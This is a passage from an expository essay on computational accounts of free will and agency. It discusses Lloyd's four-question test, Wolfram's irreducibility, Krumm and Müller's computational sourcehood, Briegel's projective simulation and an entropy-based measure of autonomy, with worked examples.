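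Lloyd then considers deciders that can also take a description of another decider, or of themselves, as input. By the same reasoning, a decider able to run any program cannot answer every question about its own future decisions. He also concludes that such a decider takes longer to simulate its own decision-making than to decide.

### The four questions

The test itself consists of four yes-or-no questions:

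1. Am I a decider? (A decider takes in what it needs for a decision, processes it and issues the result.)
2. Do I reach my decisions by recursive reasoning, which includes any process that a digital computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least in part, how I and other deciders behave?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that they have free will. He intends the fourth question as a check and says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

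For a thermostat, the correct answer to the first question is yes, since it takes in the temperature and decides whether to turn on the furnace. But it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", so a person or a more capable machine can predict it completely. It is also too simple to simulate itself. Lloyd concludes that it does not regard itself as having free will.

A computer's or smartphone's operating system does much better. It decides which programs run and when to interrupt them, it can run any program if it has enough memory, and it must take account of itself when it allocates memory and processing time. Lloyd imagines a user interviewing one. It says that it uses sophisticated algorithms to make decisions and cannot know the results until it has run them, and it crashes when the user asks whether it decides of its own free will. Lloyd judges that it seems to meet all the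 criteria, and adds that meeting them does not require consciousness.

The interview is fiction, and Lloyd admits that programmers have not set up operating systems to answer personal questions. A very simple device could also give the right answers if somebody hard-wired it to reply yes, yes, yes, no to any four questions. This does not trouble Lloyd, because he intends the test to help deciders examine their own sense of freedom, not to convince an observer, and those who cheat fool only themselves. But it seriously limits the test's use to an investigator studying a machine, because the answers are only as reliable as the machine's ability to report truthfully on itself. What language models say about their own freedom has the same problem.

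The third and fourth questions are looser than the theorems behind them. Lloyd says that a decider that answers yes to the third can perform any computation, given enough memory. But a delivery robot that forecasts how quickly its battery will run down is simulating part of its own behaviour, and it may be able to compute very little else. The theorems behind the fourth question rule out predicting all of one's decisions, but a woman who says on Monday that she will have coffee on Tuesday, and does, has predicted one of hers and can truthfully answer yes.

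### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern methods that work for every possible decider, and neither implies that any particular machine is hard to predict. The table of deciders includes one that always answers no, which is easy to predict. If a decider will only ever face a thousand questions, someone can run it once on each and write down the answers. Looking up an answer is then quick, however long the decider takes to reach it.

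Such lists soon become impractical. A robot that chose its route from a black-and-white picture of only 300 pixels could receive about $2 \times 10^{90}$ pictures. But a much shorter rule may predict its choice, such as that it takes the road whenever the left half of the picture is dark. Lloyd's theorems can't rule out such a shortcut for any individual machine.

Lloyd goes beyond his proof when he writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. The proof shows that every general predictor will fail to answer before the decider on some decisions, but it does not show how common those decisions are. It also measures time in computational steps rather than seconds, so a predictor with much faster hardware could go through every step of a decision and still finish first. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than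 real time and tells them their decision before they have finished deliberating.

The halting argument has another gap, because it assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic computer with a fixed memory of $n$ bits and no new input must stop or start repeating itself within $2^n$ steps, so whether it will reach a decision is always computable in principle. This is little help in practice, since a single kilobyte of memory allows about $10^{2466}$ states. Lloyd mentions the memory gap and asks readers to assume that the operating system can obtain more memory when it needs it. He offers the time-limited theorem partly because he knows that results about uncomputability may not apply to real machines.

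Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, nevertheless treats undecidability as necessary for autonomy. Azadi defines an autonomous agent as a system that has internal states not fully determined by its immediate inputs, generates actions partly by its own internal logic, and can both read and change its surroundings. Azadi argues that to achieve arbitrary goals, such an agent must be able to carry out any computation, so no general method can answer some questions about its future behaviour. The proof treats the surroundings as the agent's memory and chooses a rule that makes the agent imitate a universal computer. This shows only that such an agent could be universal. The delivery robot also fits the definition, but its rule only ever chooses between two paths, and it does not need to achieve arbitrary goals. A lemma in the same article confirms that the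 behaviour of machines with finite memory is decidable.

An example from Lloyd's own life illustrates the gap between the theorems and the feeling of freedom. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife knew all along what he would order because she had noticed his habit, not because she had simulated his brain. He could have predicted his order just as easily by thinking about his previous lunches.

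Her success does not contradict the theorems, since her method works for one man in one restaurant. But it suggests that the theorems don't explain why he felt free, because he had the feeling even though his order was easy to compute. People also fail to predict their own sneezes, yet they don't think of them as free choices. Being unable to predict oneself is therefore apparently neither necessary for feeling free nor enough to produce the feeling.

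Lloyd says that his test concerns whether a decider *believes* it has free will. He suggests that a compatibilist can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take them to explain a central illusion.

### A robot that rightly believes in its free will

The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Lenore Blum also want to explain how a deterministic machine could believe itself free, but they disagree with Lloyd about the cause. Their example in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) is a robot whose brain is a "Conscious Turing Machine". At every tick of a clock, many specialised processors submit small pieces of information to a competition. The winning piece enters a tiny short-term memory, which immediately broadcasts it to all the processors. Blum and Blum call the broadcast pieces the machine's conscious thoughts. The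 design normally uses chance, but they replace the chance with a pseudo-random generator and a stored starting value so that the robot can exist in a completely deterministic world.

Suppose the robot is playing chess. Two processors suggest different moves, and a broadcast goes out that the position deserves careful thought. Until the robot works out the consequences, every part of its brain can access the information that it has several options, but no part can access which one it will choose. When it finally moves, it can explain part of its reasoning from the record of broadcasts, but it has no access to most of what its processors did, so some of its decisions will seem to come from nowhere.

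According to Blum and Blum, the feeling of free will comes from recognising that one has choices and must keep deliberating to select among them, and unpredictability is only a side effect. Their account fits Lloyd's lunch choices better than his own theory does, because he was deliberating even though the outcome was easy to foresee.

Blum and Blum say that such a robot can "rightly and firmly believe in its own free will". But they define free will as the ability to violate physics, which they say nothing has, so a robot that believes it has free will in this sense is wrong. Its belief is right only if it concerns what they call the *exercise* of free will, which is choosing the option it thinks has the greatest utility. Most compatibilists would want to know more about how the robot came to choose as it does. Blum and Blum set one condition on this, which is that the robot's deliberation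 is not autonomous if an outside operator controls it through a special processor whose messages always win the competition. But a decision made under threat of pain or death is still autonomous, because the robot weighs the threat against its other considerations.

Philosophers also disagree about what people feel when they feel free. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, a survey of the debate, describes Terence Horgan's view that we experience our movements as coming from ourselves, not as effects of our mental states. If Horgan is right, neither Lloyd's fourth question nor a list of options broadcast around a robot's brain captures the whole experience.

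### Computational irreducibility

Ten years before Lloyd, Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* gave a similar explanation of why we seem free, based on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do takes almost as many steps of computation as the process itself.

Many processes are reducible. An astronomer with a formula for a planet's orbit can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without following it through the years between. The delivery robot's pseudo-random number generator is also reducible, because it repeats every 16 trips. Since 16 divides a million exactly, after a million trips the generator will be back in its starting state and the robot will take the road.

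Wolfram's examples are mostly cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change at each step. A fixed rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours. Of three automata that Wolfram compares, two quickly settle into repetitive patterns, so an observer can work out a much later row directly. The third produces such an intricate pattern that running it seems to be the only way to find out what comes next. Some other automata look complicated but have shortcuts, and for these Wolfram can get the result of a million steps from a calculation of 20 steps, because one million has 20 binary digits.

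This obstacle differs from the one in the logistic map, where the forecaster lacks the exact starting value. Wolfram stresses that a forecaster who knows an irreducible process's rule and starting state perfectly must still compute every step. He also argues, in a way much like Lloyd's, that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. A universal system can imitate any other system, including one designed to outrun it, so that other system would also have to outrun itself.

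Wolfram suspects that the brain is irreducible in this sense. In his view, its components follow definite laws, but no shorter set of laws describes what they do together. He thinks this could make us seem free without any randomness or continual input from outside. He says that in practice we regard a system as free mainly because we cannot readily predict it, and he is willing to say that a cellular automaton shows an analogue of free will by that criterion.

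Much of this remains conjecture. His third automaton appears to be irreducible, but he has not proved that it has no shortcut, and his book does not give an exact mathematical definition of irreducibility. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one. Roughly, a function is irreducible if every efficient way to compute its value at $n$ also computes its values at $1, 2, \ldots, n-1$. It is unclear how many functions satisfy this definition.

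Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and artificial intelligence, raised a more basic objection in 2013. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) quotes him calling Wolfram's explanation "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". Irreducibility may explain why a will *seems* free, but it does not show that it is free. The same objection applies to Lloyd, although he claims less.

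### John the cook and the computer in the safe

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller accept Bringsjord's objection and try to get closer to actual freedom. They imagine John, a talented and emotional cook who decides every morning which of thousands of dishes to make for breakfast. One day he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Another day he makes pho in memory of their travels in Vietnam.

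The story takes place in a deterministic world. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail, load the data into a powerful computer and lock the computer in a safe. There it simulates the night and the following morning and correctly predicts the Canadian omelette.

*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), an earlier version of the article, describes two possible outcomes. If the computer finishes before breakfast, the scientists can tell John that they knew his choice before he had thought of his wife. If it finishes after breakfast, they can open the safe in front of him and point out that its contents depended only on the state of his apartment the night before. In both cases, the scientists seem entitled to say that his thoughts that morning made no difference.

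Krumm and Müller argue that whether that conclusion is justified cannot depend on how long the computer took. The threat to John's freedom is that something apparently reproduced his decision without the thoughts he considers essential to it, and a slow computer does this as well as a fast one. If they are right, Lloyd's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility address the wrong question, because both are about whether a predictor can save time.

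Krumm and Müller are more interested in whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife. If it could predict the omelette in some unrelated way, John would have reason to worry. But if every successful simulation must contain a counterpart of his grief and memories, we can identify John with the pattern of thoughts and emotions that his brain carries, rather than with the particular matter in his apartment. On this view, the safe contained a second copy of John, and it was still John who chose the omelette. Krumm and Müller call this property *computational sourcehood*.

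They conjecture that it is common. A universal computer can reproduce the output of any other machine if it has the machine's description and input. According to the conjecture, for a large class of machines, every universal computer must, on most inputs, pass through an exact image of each of the machine's states in order. The computer may take any amount of time and do other things in between.

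The conjecture concerns computers that get the answer right on every input, so Lloyd's lunches are not a counterexample. His wife predicted his decisions without reproducing his thoughts, but her rule would have failed if the kitchen had run out of chillies or the couple had gone somewhere else. For the same reason, the conjecture would leave open whether someone could predict John by a simpler method on ordinary mornings. It also permits exceptions for some inputs, which matters more for a real cook than for a Turing machine. A universal computer could store a list of John's breakfasts for any finite number of evenings. That list might cover every evening John will ever have, whereas a finite list covers almost none of the infinitely many inputs that a Turing machine can receive.

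### Attempts at a definition

To prove the conjecture, Krumm and Müller first need to define exactly what it means for one machine to contain an image of another. This is easy for the standard universal machines in textbooks. In each cycle, one designed by Frederick Hennie copies the simulated machine's current state and symbol into a reserved area, finds the rule that applies to them and updates the simulated tape. At the end of a cycle, an observer can easily see what the simulated machine is doing.

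We can write this as a formula. Let $C_T(x, t)$ be the complete configuration of machine $T$ after $t$ steps on input $x$, meaning everything on its tapes together with its internal state and the positions of its reading heads. Let $C_U(p_T x, t')$ be the configuration of the universal machine $U$ after $t'$ steps, when it has received the description $p_T$ as well as $x$. Then $U$ contains an image of $T$ if there is a suitable read-out function $\varphi$ such that

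$$C_T(x, t) = \varphi\big(C_U(p_T x, t')\big)$$

for every $t$, at some later and later series of times $t'$.

Some universal machines do not simulate every other machine in this way, contrary to Krumm and Müller's initial claim. Consider a machine that calculates an enormous prime number and then stops without any output. A programmer can add a check to a universal machine so that it stops at once when given the description of the prime-calculating machine. The results are the same, but the universal machine has skipped all the steps. Adding idle internal states to the prime-calculating machine yields infinitely many further exceptions. Krumm and Müller therefore limited the claim to a large class of machines that are neither trivial nor extremely inefficient, but they have not specified this class exactly.

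They then tried to require that $\varphi$ be simple, which was the harder problem. If the read-out must take the configuration exactly as it stands, even Hennie's machine fails, because its tape also contains the description of $T$. If every computable function is permitted, the definition becomes worthless. They show this with a machine that only counts its own steps. A read-out function can take the count $t$, run $T$ for $t$ steps itself and report the result. By this standard, the clock on John's kitchen wall would simulate John, since someone with the scan from the night before could see that ten hours had passed and calculate what John must be doing.

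Limiting the read-out's time does not help. The counting machine makes one mark per step, so a read-out function limited to a constant multiple of the time needed to read the marks can still run $T$ for as many steps as there are marks. A stricter limit would not leave it enough time to read the tape.

Requiring simplicity can also exclude too much. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that follows $T$ step by step but keeps nearly all of $T$'s working memory encrypted, decrypting only the one or two cells it needs at each step. Calculating the key takes exponentially many steps. Intuitively, this machine goes through all of $T$'s steps, yet no simple function can extract them. Their argument is informal and depends on three assumptions that they state but do not prove, such as that for some machines the encryption cannot be bypassed.

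Krumm and Müller's latest proposal replaces simplicity with preservation of structure. If two configurations of $T$ are close, the corresponding configurations of $U$ must be close too. The counting machine fails this condition because two configurations of $T$ that differ in a single symbol can correspond to counts or inputs that are very far apart. The encrypted simulation is more likely to meet it, since changing one symbol in $T$'s memory changes only one encrypted symbol. But Krumm and Müller do not yet have a satisfactory definition of "close", and they doubt that the obvious choice, counting the symbols that differ, is the best one. Without that definition and an exact description of the class of machines, the conjecture has no final form and remains unproved.

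A proof would not give investigators a practical test either. To show that a robot had computational sourcehood, they would need a mathematical argument about every possible universal computer, and they could not replace it by observing or dismantling the robot. The property would also probably be very common, since Krumm and Müller expect many computational processes to have it and the definition does not require a process to have goals or information about its surroundings. This is consistent with their account, which presents the property as one aspect of free agency, but something else would have to distinguish John from a complicated cellular automaton.

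Incompatibilists can also return to the story of Diana and Ernie. To be sure that Ernie would commit the murder, Diana may have had to work through his whole life in advance, including every thought that led to the murder. Ernie would then be the computational source of his act, but Diana would still have created him to commit it.

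## Briegel's learning agent: memory combined with chance

Diana could plan Ernie's crime because everything he would do followed from his starting state and what later happened to him. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011), by Hans Briegel, a physicist at the University of Innsbruck, describes an agent whose actions would not follow in this way. Briegel wants to show that a system can obey physical law in every part and still originate some of its own behaviour. He doesn't claim to explain consciousness, the workings of the brain or conscious human choice. His agent is a design for a learning machine that he thinks engineers could build with existing technology.

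### From reflexes to simulation

Briegel argues that people hesitate to ascribe free will to computers because a computer's program fixes its next step for any given input, so another machine could work out what it will do. Making the program random doesn't help, because the agent then becomes "the slave of a random program", a phrase Briegel borrows from Sandu Popescu.

In a reflex agent, the present input triggers the action directly. The roundworm *C. elegans* and the sea slug *Aplysia* can learn, but in Briegel's view learning only changes the circuits between stimulus and response, and their actions are still reflexes. Humans and other primates can go over past experiences in memory without immediately acting on them.

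Memory makes the agent less dependent on its present input, but if a stored record of past inputs fixes its action, the action still depends entirely on inputs, just earlier ones. Briegel calls this "time-delayed enslavery". A robot that avoids the park because a fence blocked it yesterday is responding to yesterday's input. A delay line, which repeats every input a fixed time later, is the extreme case. The same question arises for a language model that keeps notes on earlier conversations. Briegel leaves out the agent's starting state, which also affects what it does, but the manufacturer chose that state, so including it would not make the agent freer.

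Briegel proposes putting chance inside the agent's memory, where it recombines remembered episodes before the agent acts. This produces variations on things that have happened to the agent, including some it has never experienced, and the agent can act on one of them. Briegel regards such an action as self-generated because the variation arises within the agent and the agent's own experience limits the range of variations. By contrast, random disturbances in the motors would only make the agent erratic, and random erasure of its memory would destroy what it had learned.

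### Projective simulation

Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, describe the design in enough detail to program it. The agent's memory is a network of clips, which are short fragments of remembered or invented experience. In the simplest version, each clip holds a single percept (an input as the agent perceives it) or a single action. The agent repeats a cycle of four steps:

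1. An input $x$ activates the clip that represents it.
2. Activity jumps from clip to clip at random. Stronger connections make a jump more probable.
3. When this random walk reaches the clip for an action, the agent can carry out the action. Briegel and De las Cuevas call this coupling out.
4. The environment rewards the action or does not, and the agent adjusts its connections.

If percept clips connect directly to action clips, the probability of jumping from the clip for $x$ to the clip for action $a$ is

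$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{h(x,a)}{\sum_{a'} h(x,a')}$$

where $h(x,a)$ is the weight of the connection between them. All weights start at 1, so at first every action is equally probable. After each cycle $n$, the agent updates every weight by the rule

$$h_{n+1}(x,a) = h_n(x,a) - \gamma\,[h_n(x,a) - 1] + \lambda_n(x,a)$$

Here $\lambda_n(x,a)$ is the size of the reward if the agent has just responded to $x$ with $a$, and zero for every other connection. The forgetting rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, pulls every weight back towards 1.

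Suppose the delivery robot has one percept, the fork, and two actions, going through the park and taking the road. It never forgets ($\gamma = 0$) and earns a reward of 1 whenever it goes through the park.

| Rewarded trips through the park | Weight of park | Weight of road | Probability of park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |

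Trips by road earn no reward and leave the weights unchanged. If the robot did forget, with $\gamma = 0.1$, three rewarded trips in a row would raise the weight of the park to only 3.71. The weight could never exceed 11, because at that point forgetting would cancel the reward from each trip. The probability of choosing the park could therefore never exceed 11/12.

So far, the robot acts on the first action clip that its random walk reaches. Briegel and De las Cuevas also let the agent reflect. Each connection carries an "emotion tag", which records whether the action earned a reward the last time the agent took it in response to that percept. If the walk reaches an action without a favourable tag, the agent doesn't perform it but goes back to the percept clip and tries again. It can do this for up to $R$ rounds, and in the last round it must perform whatever comes up. Its probability of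 choosing the rewarded action is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^R$$

With $p = 0.8$ and two rounds, the robot chooses the park 96% of the time. The weights and tags are part of its internal state $s$, and each jump uses a new random term $r$.

### Guarding a row of doors

Briegel and De las Cuevas tested the design with a simulated game called invasion. An attacker and a defender face each other at one door in a row of doors. The attacker shows an arrow, disappears, and comes back at the next door to the left or right. The defender has to get there first, but initially doesn't know what the arrows mean. If it moves at random, it blocks the attacker half the time.

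The researchers averaged the results of 1,000 agents. Agents that never forgot approached a success rate of 100%. Forgetful agents levelled off lower, at about 96% for $\gamma = 1/50$ and 83% for $\gamma = 1/10$, according to an approximate formula in the article. At step 250, the attacker reversed the meaning of the arrows, so the agents' habits usually sent them to the wrong door. The forgetful agents recovered faster. To see why, suppose the delivery robot never forgets, and its weights have reached 100 for the park and 1 for the road. If the reward then moves to the road, the robot will make an average of 100 more trips through the park before it first tries the road.

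In a variation, the attacker switched from red arrows to blue ones with the same meanings. Agents with connections between clips of the same shape learned the blue arrows faster, because a blue arrow's clip could lead to the red one's. When these connections became too strong, the random walk could jump back and forth between the red and blue clips for a long time before reaching an action.

To test the creation of new clips, the researchers let the defender move in two dimensions. After the defender had learned to move left, right, up and down, the attacker began moving diagonally to the upper right. The defender earned a reward of 1 for moving right or up and 4 for doing both at once, but it had no clip for the diagonal move. Once its connections to "right" and "up" had both become strong enough, the program merged the two clips into a new one, which let the defender move diagonally.

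The diagonal move was new to the agent, although the programmers had written the rule for merging clips and had forbidden combinations such as left with right. Briegel accepts that such rules determine what the agent can conceive. In this demonstration, the clips also merged because the weights crossed a threshold, not because of a chance jump at that moment.

The experiments show that the agent learns but not that it is free. Two established methods, experience replay and Dyna-style planning, learned the invasion game about as well as the agent did. Any case for the agent's freedom must therefore rest on how it reaches its decisions rather than on its success rate.

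### Where chance enters a decision

Briegel says his proposal might count as a two-stage model. Such models try to avoid the dilemma of determinism and chance by using chance to generate the options but not to select among them. For example, a random process might generate a third route for the delivery robot, which the robot then takes because it is the shortest. McCall and Lowe, in *Indeterminist Free Will*, also defend undetermined choice by specifying more precisely where in the decision the indeterminism occurs.

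This arrangement protects the agent's control over the selection. But if the options and the agent's reasons together determine the selection, the agent could have acted differently only if different options had occurred to it, and it did not control which options came up.

Projective simulation does not separate the two stages so clearly. Without reflection, the last jump to an action is as random as the others. A robot with weights of 4 and 1 takes the road on one trip in five, even if it has never earned a reward there. Reflection is closer to a selection stage, because the agent uses the tag to accept or reject the action reached by the random walk. In the last round, though, it performs whatever action comes up. Rewards also select among actions, but they arrive after the action and so affect only later decisions.

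Brembs (2013), who has his own two-stage account, called the design a proof of principle of how free will could exist in physical objects, including non-biological ones. But the design can prove this only to people who already agree that free will consists of chance and memory working together in this way, and people who raise the luck objection dispute that.

### The luck objection

The luck objection is that if the same past could have led an agent to do either of two things, the difference between them seems to be luck. Carstensen says in a University of Munich thesis that the problem is becoming more pressing because science increasingly offers probabilistic models. Peter van Inwagen's version, the replay argument, resembles the example of the delivery robot returning to the same fork a thousand times. In his argument, Alice tells the truth when she could have lied. If the world went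 back to the moment before her choice a hundred times, and she lied in some of the replays, her actual choice would look like a coin toss.

Replays are a thought experiment for a person, but an engineer could actually run them on an artificial agent. An outside disturbance, such as a cosmic ray, might spoil one of the replays. The problem remains, because the engineer can discard the spoiled replays and the rest will still differ.

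Müller and Briegel (2018) reply in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, using projective simulation. Thomas Müller, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, is not the Markus Müller who wrote about John the cook. Müller and Briegel defend only free agency, which they regard as a precondition of free will that many animals satisfy. A free agent must make a causal difference to what happens, must not respond rigidly, and must be flexible and able to learn. Its actions must also make sense for it, which they do if it acts on its own considerations and its memory develops in a meaningful way.

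Their example is a cat on the floor beside a sunny desk where her owner is typing. The sight reminds her of how warm the desk is. She then either jumps up or remembers that her owner once paid attention to her when she disturbed him. From this second memory, she either jumps or remembers him brushing her off the desk. From the third memory, she either walks away or goes back to thinking about the warmth. If both possibilities are equally probable at every point, each round of deliberation gives a probability of

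$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

that she jumps, 1/8 that she walks away and 1/8 that she starts again. Ignoring the rounds that only start again, the probability that she eventually jumps is

$$\frac{3/4}{3/4 + 1/8} = \frac{6}{7}$$

In a hundred replays, the cat would jump about 86 times. Müller and Briegel argue that this count describes her from the outside and leaves out how each action came about. If she walks away, it is because she has just remembered being brushed off the desk. Replacing this process with a coin toss at the same odds would break the connection between her memories and her action. A later reward would also have no path of associations to strengthen, so she could not learn from the result in the same way.

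They also point out that the cat never has to choose between jumping and walking away at a single moment. At each point, the alternative to acting is to continue deliberating. On average she deliberates for three steps, but for about 2.8 when she jumps and 4.4 when she walks away. (In a more complicated network, both actions could be possible after the same number of steps.)

Müller and Briegel admit that nothing fully explains why the cat did one thing *rather than* the other, but they argue that we don't usually demand such an explanation. They illustrate this with a joke in which a mother gives her son two ties, sees him wearing one and asks what was wrong with the other. The son may have had a good reason to wear the tie he chose without having any reason to reject the other.

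This is a good answer to the claim that undetermined actions are unintelligible. It is less successful against the claim that they are a matter of luck, because it only moves the luck to an earlier point. Suppose the cat reaches the memory of her owner's attention in two replays, then jumps in one but remembers being brushed off and walks away in the other. Her history and all her connections are the same in both replays until then, so they cannot explain the difference. Her memories make either action reasonable, but they don't give her control over which one occurs. That may be enough for free agency, and Müller and Briegel leave open whether moral responsibility requires more.

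It also isn't clear that an artificial agent has considerations of its own. In the story, the clips contain warmth, attention and an unpleasant experience, which matter to a cat. In the invasion game, the clips are labels in a computer's memory, and the researchers decide what earns a reward. Anyone who controls the rewards can train the delivery robot to take either route. Müller and Briegel acknowledge that it is hard to say what makes an action good *for* an artefact. They avoid having to answer this in general by making it sufficient that the agent acts on its own considerations. But a machine can meet that condition only if the contents of its clips count as considerations.

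### A pseudo-random memory

An engineer could replace the source of chance in any of these agents with a pseudo-random number generator. The formulas only require jumps to occur with the right probabilities, so with a good generator the robot would learn just as quickly and the cat would still jump about six times out of seven. Each agent's memories would still lead to its actions, and rewards would still strengthen the connections it had used. The only practical disadvantage is that someone who knew the generator, its current number and the rest of the agent's state could predict the next action.

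But the agent would now be deterministic, because the generator's number would be part of its internal state. By Briegel's argument, the agent's past would still determine its actions, and that past would now include the generator's starting value.

Briegel therefore insists on real randomness. He accepts that the origin of the noise usually makes no practical difference, but says it matters in principle here. Physicists can already generate quantum randomness in the laboratory, and he argues that quantum events in the ion channels of nerve cells also produce noise in the brain. He concludes that a robot with a quantum source of randomness could be free even if human freedom turned out to be an illusion.

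Briegel prefers chance in memory to an ordinary randomised program because, he says, a random change in a logic circuit may make its output meaningless, whereas a variation on a remembered episode is likely to remain relevant to what the agent is doing. This reason has nothing to do with quantum physics, since a pseudo-random variation would be just as relevant. The argument plausibly explains how variation can be useful to an agent, and compatibilists can accept it without accepting that the variation must be undetermined.

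Müller and Briegel doubt that a deterministic free agent is possible, but they do not rule it out in their article. Their condition that an agent must not respond rigidly could mean two things. They introduce it with the example of a thermostat, which is rigid because its response depends only on its input. A deterministic machine with memory isn't rigid in this sense, because its responses also depend on its past. When they apply the condition to projective simulation, however, they point out that several actions are possible with the same input *and* the same internal state, which is true only of a stochastic machine. An agent with a pseudo-random generator would meet the condition in the first sense but not in the second.

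They also give a technical reason for not using pseudo-random numbers, which would prevent a straightforward quantum version of the model. Briegel and De las Cuevas had already outlined such a version, in which the agent's memory can be in a combination of several clips at once and different paths through it interfere with one another. Later work suggests that this could speed up deliberation. But greater speed wouldn't necessarily make the agent freer, and Briegel says that quantum effects of this kind are not essential to his account of freedom. Projective simulation also has applications in robotics and in the design of new quantum experiments, which Müller and Briegel mention as developments of the model, not as further evidence of free agency.

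Real randomness does add the categorical ability to do otherwise, since the same agent in the same state could have taken the other path. An outside observer could not detect this ability, for the reason Hadley gives, but an engineer could look for it by inspecting the source of the random numbers. It is harder to say why it should matter to the agent. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply to Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell's defence of libertarian free will, argues that Potter and Mitchell have not shown that an open future makes agents more responsible than they would be in a deterministic world. The same objection applies here. If two robots have the same memories, rewards and habits, and only one has a quantum source of randomness, that robot has more possible futures but no more influence over which of them comes about.

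## Small simulated machines: measuring how far behaviour comes from within

Briegel's agent owes its actions partly to its own memory, but his design doesn't include a way to measure how much. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) propose a tentative measure of autonomy for any system with states and surroundings. They suggest that an autonomous system's surroundings do not fully determine what it does next, and that its own present state helps determine it. A puppet lacks autonomy in this sense because its strings determine its movements. A die lacks it too, because how it lies now has no effect on how it will land.

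### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain someone is about an outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The delivery robot that takes the park route with probability 0.7 has 0.88 bits, a robot that takes it 999 times in 1,000 has about 0.01, and a robot that always takes it has none.

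Learning one thing often reduces uncertainty about another, and the average reduction is the mutual information between the two. Conditional mutual information is the reduction for somebody who already knows some third thing, which in this case is the history of the surroundings. If $X$ stands for the inputs that an observer takes into account, the autonomy of a system is

$$A = I(S_{\text{next}}; S_{\text{now}} \mid X) = H(S_{\text{next}} \mid X) - H(S_{\text{next}} \mid S_{\text{now}}, X)$$

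The score is the number of bits by which seeing the machine's present state reduces a forecaster's uncertainty about what comes next, when the forecaster already knows the machine's rules and its list of inputs.

### Four machines

Four very small machines show how this works. At every step, each receives a new bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before.

A copier takes its input as its next state. Both forecasters know the input, so neither is uncertain and the score is 0.

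A coin-flipper ignores its input and sets its state by tossing a fair coin. Seeing the present state doesn't help to predict the next toss, so both forecasters are uncertain by 1 bit and the machine scores $1 - 1 = 0$. It is as unpredictable as a one-bit machine can be, and its input doesn't determine its behaviour, yet it scores no higher than the copier. At least in this case, the measure avoids the mistake of treating unpredictability as autonomy.

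A toggle, like the lamp with a push-button, changes its state when the input is 1 and keeps it when the input is 0. Its rule is $s' = s \oplus x$, where $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the toggle's starting state is unknown, a forecaster who sees only the inputs knows when the state changed but not what it changed from, and so is uncertain by 1 bit. The forecaster who sees the state has no uncertainty, so the score is 1.

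A delay line with two cells moves each input into its first cell and the first cell's old content into the second. Someone who knows only the current input can't predict what the second cell will hold next, so the score is again 1. The second cell will hold the previous input, so the score drops to 0 if $X$ includes that input as well.

| Machine | Score if $X$ is the current input | Score if $X$ is the last two inputs | Score if the start and all inputs are known |
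|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toggle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay line | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A delay line with 1,001 cells would score 1,000 bits if the observer knew only the current input, although it only passes the bits along. A high score based on a short history may therefore mean only that a machine stores a lot. Bertschinger (2009), summarising this research in *Autonomy*, also reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Briegel complains that memory of this kind, which he calls "time-delayed enslavery", gives a machine no independence.

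### What the manufacturer knows

The toggle looks better than the delay line, because its score stays at 1 however many recent inputs the forecasters add to their list. Its state after $t$ steps is

$$s_t = s_0 \oplus x_0 \oplus x_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus x_{t-1}$$

and a single unknown bit in this sum leaves the result completely open. But a forecaster who has the starting state and every input since can calculate the present state. Seeing it then adds nothing, and the score is 0. If the forecaster has all the inputs and is only 90% sure that the toggle started at 0, the score is 0.47.

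In any deterministic machine, the present state and input determine the next state, so the score reduces to $H(S_{\text{next}} \mid X)$, the machine's unpredictability to someone who knows only the inputs in $X$. The starting state and the inputs together determine every later state, so the score is zero for anyone who knows both.

The company that built the delivery robot may be in that position, because it set the starting state in the factory and may log everything the robot's sensors pick up. The company would then calculate that the robot has no autonomy, while a neighbour could calculate a positive score for the same robot on the same day. An incompatibilist might welcome the company's result, which resembles the conclusion of the Consequence Argument. A compatibilist will answer that the robot's state affects its behaviour as much as before and that the company merely knows more about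 it. That answer seems right about the measure, because a number that changes when someone reads a log can't show whether the robot or the company is the source of the robot's actions.

A score can stay above zero even for an observer who knows the starting state and all the inputs, but only if chance affects the machine's state and the machine retains the effect. Suppose the toggle has a fault that gives it a one-in-ten chance at each step of doing the opposite of what it should. After a few dozen steps, a forecaster who knows the starting state and the inputs has practically no idea what state the toggle is in, an uncertainty of 1 bit. A forecaster who sees the present state is uncertain only about whether the toggle will malfunction next, which is 0.47 bits. The score is the difference, 0.53 bits.

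This resembles Briegel's combination of memory and chance, but here the chance is a defect, and a loose connection doesn't give a lamp more control over its light. If the malfunctions came from a pseudo-random generator, the score would again be 0 for anyone who knew the generator's rule and starting value.

### State, surroundings and the line between them

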